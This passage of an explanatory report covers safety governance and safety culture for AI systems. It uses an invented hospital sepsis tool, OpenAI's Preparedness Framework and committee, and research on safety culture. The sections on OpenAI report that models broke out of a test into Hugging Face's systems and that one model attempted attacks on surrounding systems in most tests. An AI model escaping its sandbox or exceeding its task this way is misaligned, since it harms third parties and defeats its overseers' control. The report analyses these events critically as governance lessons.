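| Nurse | A response to one warning, with a reason | Nothing |
| Nurse in charge, at any hour | The tool on one ward | The medical director agrees |
| Medical director | The tool in the whole hospital | The team tests the repair and updates the safety case |
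| Supplier | A faulty version in every hospital | The supplier tests a new version and tells its customers what changed |
| Regulator | Sale or use of the product | The supplier satisfies the regulator |

Stopping the tool also puts patients at risk, since staff treat about 100 more patients in time each year with it than they did without it. The nurse in charge therefore needs paper checklists within reach and the assurance that nobody will punish her for a cautious decision that proves unnecessary.

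### England's clinical safety standards

In England, two standards divide the safety work on health software between its manufacturers (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160). In the versions published in 2018, each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. Each side must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case report, which its safety officer has to approve. Senior managers provide the staff and money, and authorise the release or deployment.

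After the March incident, an entry in the hospital's hazard log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with sepsis gets no warning because the score leaves out a blood count |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, leading to death or permanent organ damage |
| Cause | The laboratory files results under a code that the software does not accept |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 |
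| Controls | The phone shows "blood count missing"; the laboratory announces changes two weeks ahead |
| Evidence | Test records from the new machine produce correct scores |
| Remaining risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5 |
| Owner | Head of the laboratory |

The scores follow an example in the NHS guidance. A risk scored 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a risk scored 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit.

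The most useful feature of the two standards is that the manufacturer gives the hospital its safety case report, so the hospital's officer can see which hazards the manufacturer expects the hospital to control. If the report assumes that staff will notice missing results, the officer can ask whether they would at four in the morning and, if not, ask the manufacturer to control the hazard instead.

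A hospital could appoint as its safety officer a doctor who has forty systems to review and one afternoon a week for the work. The officer's approval would then mean little, even if every document was in order.

### European law and a certificate

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that deploys it. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. This includes written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and a framework that sets out who is accountable for what. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

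Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the hardest of these for a hospital to provide. A training course takes a day, but a junior nurse who overrules the tool also needs senior doctors to back her.

Both articles are among the postponed high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028. The later date would apply to a sepsis tool that counts as a high-risk medical device. A hospital can also take on the provider's duties unintentionally, because Article 25 treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. Retraining the sepsis model on the hospital's own records might count as a substantial modification.

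Suppliers may instead point to a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. To certify a company, auditors check that it has an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate is useful because a company that does none of these things would be a poor choice of supplier.

The certificate covers the management system, however, and the auditors do not measure how many cases of sepsis a product misses. A company could in principle hold a valid certificate and sell a poor sepsis tool, if it had followed its own process for assessing the tool and accepting the risk. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A hospital should ask for the scope of the certificate and the list of controls that the company left out, and still test the tool on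 its own patients. European standards bodies drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17, and it is closer to the law's focus on particular products.

### What makes a safety function independent?

Suppose the hospital's clinical safety officer reports to the head of digital services, who has promised the board that the tool will be on every ward by June. The same department pays for her time. She sees a monthly summary but not the logs, and her manager can overrule her if she objects to a launch. The hospital formally has a safety officer, but she is unlikely ever to stop anything.

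She would be more independent if she reported to the board, had money to hire an outside statistician, and could open the logs without asking. Her refusal should stand unless the chief executive overturns it in writing, with reasons.

A separate reporting line is not enough. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) draws on Leveson's account of Japan's nuclear safety regulator before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The regulator lacked independence from the industry, but it also had too few staff and too little technical competence, failed to act decisively on credible warnings, and was complacent about risk. A fully independent regulator with the other four weaknesses might also have missed the danger.

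It is hard to tell whether a veto works from how often someone uses it. If a safety officer has never refused a launch, she may be powerless, or project teams may fix problems early because they expect her to refuse otherwise. The record is more informative if it also includes delays, conditions and launches that went ahead against her advice. A hospital could report those figures to its board every year.

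### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In November 2025, OpenAI's safety committee had four members and the authority to halt releases, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most...* Its leader, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described that authority more mildly, saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

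Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders ordinarily decide whether to approve them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Those leaders are also responsible for revenue, so the committee's oversight matters most when they disagree with the advisory group.

The committee's formal position is fairly strong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about safety. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and may attend all meetings of the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not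 profit, in decisions about safety and security. An earlier review by the coalition says this rule covers everything the committee decides.

Less is publicly known about the committee's resources and how it uses its powers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer about the restructuring, also raises the need for serious staff. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards and testing for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit is safety and security across all of OpenAI.

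Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account could reveal a security flaw. But a yearly count of delays and conditions would not, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee intervenes quietly or approves everything. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which shows that someone there can stop a finished model. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company, so it does not show that the committee made it.

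### Was the Preparedness team dissolved?

On 17 August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking had passed to senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

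OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

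A specialist in biology will probably judge biological risks better than a generalist, but this arrangement is weaker for dangers that combine several subjects. In July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the danger came from hacking skill combined with a readiness to exceed the task. A specialist in either one might have rated the models as tolerable. Under OpenAI's account, Jain is responsible for combining the specialists' judgments, so the arrangement depends heavily on how much time and staff she has for that work.

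### Had the models already crossed the line?

The Preparedness Framework has two risk levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At "Critical", OpenAI also has to protect against the risk during development, and promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
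- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Several critics argued that the July models had met this definition. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Johnson thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, since they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he saw room for dispute, because "all severity levels" might require flaws that give deeper control of a computer than these did.

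That doubt concerns only the first condition. The critics have a better argument under the second because it does not mention severity. Whether the models met it depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target and whether the attack was new. The framework's definition does not explain how to decide either question.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the committee's oversight. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed earlier models at High. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, but did not discuss the other, a more capable, unreleased model. On the public evidence, the critics have a serious case that OpenAI has not answered in detail.

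A similar dispute had arisen in February. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High without the safeguards that the framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Californian law prohibits developers from making misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, but this is hard to enforce if a developer can choose how to interpret its framework after the event.

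OpenAI acted more cautiously over Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A threshold of this kind should trigger action before there is proof, as it did here. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

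On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on all models at least as capable as Sol. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do.

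By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, while smaller work continued under stricter controls. It also describes a test, based on the July incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

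That result is encouraging, although a model may behave better in a test than in real use. The larger problem is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided which models had crossed it, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Its announcement does not mention the committee. For a nuclear plant, an outside regulator would make at least one of those decisions. If no regulator does this for AI, the committee could rule on disputed thresholds and publish its reasons.

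### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents and a questionnaire that some companies did not return. Eight experts then assigned the grades.

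| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework, protects people who report problems, and lets others test its models, but they cannot easily see whether staff follow the framework when they are busy. A grader who read OpenAI's rules on dangerous hacking skills in December 2025 could not have foreseen that seven months later the company would leave a model unmonitored because it had underestimated it. The grades also favour companies that publish a lot, which gives companies a useful reason to be open but can make a careful, secretive company look worse than a careless one with good documents. The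 differences between the top grades are too small to guide a buyer, though the gap between a C+ and a D probably reflects a real difference in what the companies disclose.

### When safety work does not make work safer

These officers, logs, certificates and committees all take up time that people could spend on something else. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the Australian safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan distinguish between what organisations do in the name of safety and how safe the actual work is. They argue that an organisation can do a great deal in the name of safety without making the work safer. It may keep a procedure to reassure its managers, satisfy a regulator or show that it cares, even when nobody knows whether the procedure prevents injuries.

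Procedures also accumulate. After the March incident, the hospital might add a form for each laboratory change, a weekly meeting and a training video. Each would have a plausible reason, and no manager would want to risk abolishing one shortly before another accident. If the forms take each nurse ten minutes a shift, a ward with twelve nurses a day loses two hours of care.

Research on surgical checklists shows that similar procedures can have quite different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reports no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals that had adopted checklists under pressure from the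 province. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the first group of hospitals had help in changing how surgical teams worked, while some in Ontario mainly just filled in the form.

Supporters of formal procedures can reply that judgement fails too. OpenAI's staff did not monitor the July model because they thought it less capable than it was. A rule requiring monitoring for every model in such tests would have protected them from that mistake, but it would have seemed wasteful until the weekend it was needed. When accidents are rare, it is hard to tell useful precautions from useless ones, because both can go years without visibly preventing anything.

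The hospital can test many of its procedures without waiting for an accident. It could plant a fake laboratory change and see whether the new form leads anyone to check the sepsis software. It could also ask the clinical safety officer which decisions the weekly meeting has changed in the past year. If the meeting has changed none, the hospital could cancel it for three months and let staff spend the hour on the ward. It would keep the hazard log, because the night staff need it when a score looks wrong.

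## What is safety culture, and does it make systems safer?

Safety culture usually means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight people in an organisation give to safety. Two hospitals could have the same hazard log, the same safety officer and the same rule that the nurse in charge may switch off the sepsis tool, but different safety cultures. In one hospital, a nurse switches off the tool at two in the morning and her manager thanks her. In the other, the nurse waits for the day shift because she remembers how managers treated the last person who switched it off. Culture also affects whether night staff open the hazard log, which they will do only if they expect it to help and expect nobody to mind the time it takes.

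### A term from Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from the international inquiry into the explosion of a Soviet nuclear reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986. Kroll and colleagues describe the haste behind the accident. The Soviet leadership wanted new nuclear plants quickly, and people in the industry ignored hazards to keep up. On the night of the explosion, a safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created.

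The inquiry's first report relied on a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 the same group of experts, who advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave more weight to faults in the reactor's design and found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as at the plant. Without that correction, people might have continued to use "poor safety culture" as a polite way to blame the operators.

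The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defined the term five years after the experts began using it. It describes safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The culture has two components: the framework that managers provide, such as staffing, rules and rewards, and the way staff respond to it. Good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The experts predicted that every organisation would answer "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions for self-examination.

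The definition makes it easy to find a poor culture after an accident, when everyone can see which issue deserved more attention. For example, the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor. The idea is more useful if someone can recognise a poor culture before anything goes wrong.

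### What a good culture contains

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into parts that are easier to look for. He wanted an "informed culture", in which the people who run a system know how it could fail at the moment. It depends on four others:

- In a reporting culture, staff report mistakes and near misses.
- In a just culture, they trust that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.
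- In a flexible culture, decisions pass in an emergency to whoever knows most, which at two in the morning may be a junior nurse.
- In a learning culture, the organisation acts on what it hears.

The parts depend on each other. If the hospital never fills the two nursing posts that contributed to the March incident, staff will conclude that reporting is pointless, even if their managers treat them justly.

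Other researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and the electricity grid. They called these high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises their five habits:

| Habit | What people do | For the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | After three months without a reported miss, the team goes looking for some |
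| Reluctance to simplify | Ask people with different training to interpret the same event | A nurse, a laboratory technician and a statistician each try to explain a run of low scores |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group who know what the system is doing now | Somebody on every shift knows whether blood results are late |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise handling surprises | Staff rehearse a night without the tool or the phones |
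| Loose structures | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt the work | The nurse in charge can switch the tool off |

The list is sensible, but researchers drew it from organisations that already had good records. Unless they also checked how common the habits were in similar organisations with bad records, they could not tell whether the habits caused the good records. An aircraft carrier also has more people and more time for training than most hospital wards.

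### Getting used to a warning sign

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to launch it and published her findings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers found damage to the rings on some of the boosters they recovered, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety, and let the shuttle fly again. Every safe return made it easier to approve the next flight. The engineers and managers came to expect damage that would once have been a reason to stop. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The decisions went through NASA's formal reviews, so nobody had to break the rules for it to happen.

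The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers then overruled them. The engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove that it was safe. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a culture must let dissent change decisions as well as permit it.

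The same could happen slowly at the invented hospital. The safety case for the sepsis tool assumes that blood results come back within two hours. One busy week they take three hours, and nobody is harmed. By summer they usually take four, and when a new nurse asks about the delay, colleagues say it is normal.

Warnings can also be lost before they affect a decision. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

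### How can anyone measure it?

The most common way to measure safety culture is to survey employees. Strictly, a survey measures safety climate, which is what employees say about safety at one time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) compares climate to a person's mood and culture to their personality.

Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Its safety culture questionnaire has 48 questions on eight subjects, including management's commitment to safety, just culture, and staff and equipment. Staff answer anonymously, and the surveyors then hold confidential workshops to find the reasons for the worst answers. The workshops are necessary because even a neutral answer is hard to interpret. It may mean that someone is unsure, that the question does not apply to their job, or that they would rather not answer.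 Air traffic organisations in 33 European countries have used the method, most of them more than once.

Kirwan studied how AI assistants in cockpits and control towers might affect safety culture. The assistants he had in mind did not exist yet, so he had no users to survey. Instead, three experts went through all 48 survey questions and judged how an assistant might change people's answers. They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, on just culture and reporting, and on how staff handle risk. Crews might take less care if an assistant seemed to manage safety flawlessly, but it could also provide a second check on their work. The experts found about as many possible benefits as dangers. Kirwan calls the results speculative because they come from only three people.

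One danger is that managers might use an assistant's records to police their staff. Managers at the invented hospital already do this when they bring up a nurse's slow responses to the sepsis tool at an annual review. A survey might detect the resulting mistrust, but nurses who think managers are watching them may not trust an anonymous survey either.

A hospital therefore also needs to look at what people do. It can check whether the doctor comes when a nurse calls at three in the morning about a patient with a score of only 35, and what happened after the last five people reported a problem. Counting reports is less helpful, because a ward with thirty near-miss reports a month may be more dangerous than one with three, or its staff may just be more honest.

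### Do workplaces with better scores have fewer accidents?

Workplaces with better safety culture scores usually have fewer accidents, although the difference is modest. Researchers measure the link with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no link, and a negative figure here means that better scores go with fewer accidents.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies. Of all the factors it examined, including workers' personalities and knowledge, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports that three such reviews from 2006 to 2010, including *Workplace Safety*, found correlations between −0.22 and −0.39. If safety climate scores and accidents both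 follow a bell curve and the correlation is −0.3, about 40 per cent of workplaces with better-than-average scores would have more accidents than average, compared with 60 per cent of those with worse scores.

The link with safe behaviour looks stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but in these studies employees usually rate both the climate and their own behaviour. Someone who likes their employer, or wants to seem careful, may rate both highly. Accident records avoid some of this problem, but they depend on staff reporting accidents. If people in a bad culture hide their injuries, their workplace will look safer than it is, and the measured link will be weaker than the true one.

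It is also unclear whether a poor safety culture leads to injuries or injuries lead workers to rate the culture poorly. Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, note that studies have often compared survey scores with injuries that happened before the survey. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will naturally give their employer a lower score. When Beus and colleagues tested each direction separately, injuries predicted an organisation's later scores better than its scores predicted later injuries.

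Studies that follow people over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe one that tracked hospital staff over five years. A better climate in a work group was followed by greater motivation to work safely, and safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents a year later. But climate scores did not directly predict the following year's accidents. These results are consistent with climate affecting accidents through a chain of small effects, or with it having no effect on them. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) likewise found the path from climate through behaviour to accidents less clear than people often assume.

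Morrow and colleagues' own study is one of the best on the question because it covers nearly a whole industry and uses official records of what happened. In 2010, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites answered a survey. The researchers compared each site's average score with its record for that year and the next:

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
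| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in the plant's systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The 2011 figures are more useful because the survey came first, but they do not establish cause, since a site that was badly run in 2010 was probably still badly run a year later. With only 63 sites, the true correlation with the next year's shutdowns could be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49. An unplanned shutdown is also not an accident, and may be the right response to a fault. Some of the study's other measures come from inspectors who were looking for signs of poor safety culture, so those measures partly capture the same thing as the survey.

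The detailed results show how a safety questionnaire can mislead. Nearly everyone agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, but their answers were only weakly related to how a site performed. Staff gave their lowest scores to management's commitment to safety, and those scores were more clearly related to performance. Opinions of training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, which might have led a manager to spend a lot of money on training, but the correlation fell to −0.09 the following year.

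All this evidence comes from older kinds of workplace, such as factories, hospitals and power stations. It supports building a good safety culture, but doesn't show how much harm one would prevent in an AI system.

### The Uber crash

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018 is one of the clearest cases in which investigators blamed a company's safety culture for harm from an AI system. The NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car did while its test driver was looking at her phone (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour at night as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

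| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
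| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel, too late to avoid her |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber trained its drivers to expect such pedestrians, and the drivers regularly met them, so one part of the company was preparing for a hazard that another part had left out of the software.

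Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to step in. Even after that second, the car would brake hard only if it could prevent a crash entirely, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

Other safeguards were missing too. The Volvo's emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the driver. Uber cut this role after introducing a simpler tablet for recording events, which allowed it to run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The driver had completed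 the route 73 times in self-driving mode and earned a reward for her performance.

Besides the driver's inattention, the board named several failings by Uber and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Staff applied the company's rules unevenly. For example, the driver never took any of the drug tests that company policy required.

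Most of this evidence concerns departments, plans and rules, which an investigator could list without mentioning culture. The idea of culture still helps to explain why so many safeguards were missing at once. Each decision had a reason, such as interfering radars, false alarms or the wish to run more cars, but Uber had nobody whose main job was to ask how much protection was left. The radar problem was also solvable, since Uber's engineers fixed it after the crash by changing the frequency of their own radar.

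Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it started again, it had two people in each car, a camera that warned drivers who looked away, and a new safety department. Any employee could ask for testing to stop. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but nobody can check whether they would have, because Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the division.

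### What staff at AI companies report

Outsiders know much less about safety culture at the leading AI companies than at American nuclear plants. Most of the evidence about the AI companies comes from people who have left them and people who talk to journalists.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, after co-leading its team on controlling future, much more capable AI. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI has changed a great deal since then, so the criticism is now mainly of historical interest.

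David Robinson made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 and called for the kind of care taken at a nuclear plant. Constantin quotes him as writing that his former colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He was describing what Kroll and colleagues call a permanent rush culture, in which good people take too little care because everyone around them is in a hurry. OpenAI responded by promising better safeguards and said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can improve its safeguards and still move too fast for them.

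On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

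Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An AI company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help an attacker. But even if the dismissals were justified, they may lead colleagues who do not know the facts to keep quiet. The three researchers wrote that they feared this had already happened. A company can reduce the damage by explaining clearly what staff may tell outside evaluators and by letting someone other than the managers involved judge disputed cases.

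In November 2026, Axios reported (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

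"Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and those who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. It is also unclear whether such a report is a bad sign, because Reason and the researchers of high-reliability organisations recommend open disagreement about danger. It is a bad sign if staff go to journalists because nobody inside will listen, but they may also have raised the same worries with their managers and received a serious answer.

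A marketing agency's survey found that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept silent about concerns. This is weak evidence, since marketing agencies often use surveys to attract publicity. The figure also means little unless we know how the agency chose the workers, and whether their concerns were about dangerous models or ordinary workplace problems such as deadlines.

### Can a regulator require a good culture?

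The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) attempts something like this. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, for developers of the most capable models, asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced" approach to them. It suggests several signs of such a culture:

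- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells staff every year how it protects whistleblowers, and does not retaliate against them.

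An inspector could easily check whether a company has sent out its whistleblower policy or carried out a survey, but would find it much harder to check whether staff can challenge a decision in practice. Retaliation is even harder to establish, because a company can give another reason for a dismissal, and that reason may be true. If survey results had legal consequences, managers would have a motive to let staff know which answers they wanted.

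American nuclear regulators have been more cautious. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a statement encouraging plant owners to maintain a positive safety culture but did not require it. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, criticises the NRC for calling safety culture important and then doing nothing to require one. An NRC review makes this caution easier to understand. It found that regulators' role in fostering a strong safety culture was unclear and that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators.

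Morrow and colleagues' results also suggest that regulators should not pass or fail a company on its survey score. Across 63 sites, the overall score accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences in the next year's shutdowns, so a regulator who punished every site with a low score would often punish the wrong sites. A low score is still a good reason to ask questions. A regulator could ask an AI company for the last twenty concerns that staff raised about a launch, who dealt with them, and what changed as a result. These records would be harder to fake than a policy, especially if the regulator could interview some of the staff who raised the concerns.

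### Can anyone build one on purpose?

Kroll and colleagues doubt that managers can install a safety culture. They see culture as growing out of an organisation's history, including who has power over whom. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warned that engineers often treat culture as a tool, like an operating system for a computer. Their example is companies that appoint an official critic. Experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the criticism as part of a procedure. A critic also needs independence, information, protection and some influence over the decision.

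This is a strong argument against posters and slogans, but it does not show that managers are powerless. Kroll and colleagues themselves report that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety by helping people overcome barriers such as hierarchy. The hospital cannot order its nurses to trust their managers, but trust may follow if it stops using response times in annual reviews, fills the vacant posts and thanks the next nurse who switches the tool off unnecessarily.

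The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more basic objection, which was that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. He argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that society should abandon the most dangerous of them.

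The sepsis tool is fairly loosely coupled. If it fails, a nurse may still notice that a patient is ill, and the hospital can go back to paper. An AI agent that can change forty scan appointments in a minute is closer to the tightly coupled systems Perrow described. Making each change wait ten minutes for a nurse's approval would loosen the coupling, and would do more for safety than improving the nurses' attitudes.

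A further difficulty for AI companies is that people in the field disagree about the main risks. Pilots agree that they must not crash, and a crash would hurt them too. At an AI company, one person may worry about losing control of a future model and another about bad medical advice today, and each may think the other is wasting time. Developers also seldom suffer when a model fails, and it is hard to practise for a danger nobody has seen. Hospitals are better placed because everybody on a ward agrees that missing sepsis is bad, and most have seen what it does.

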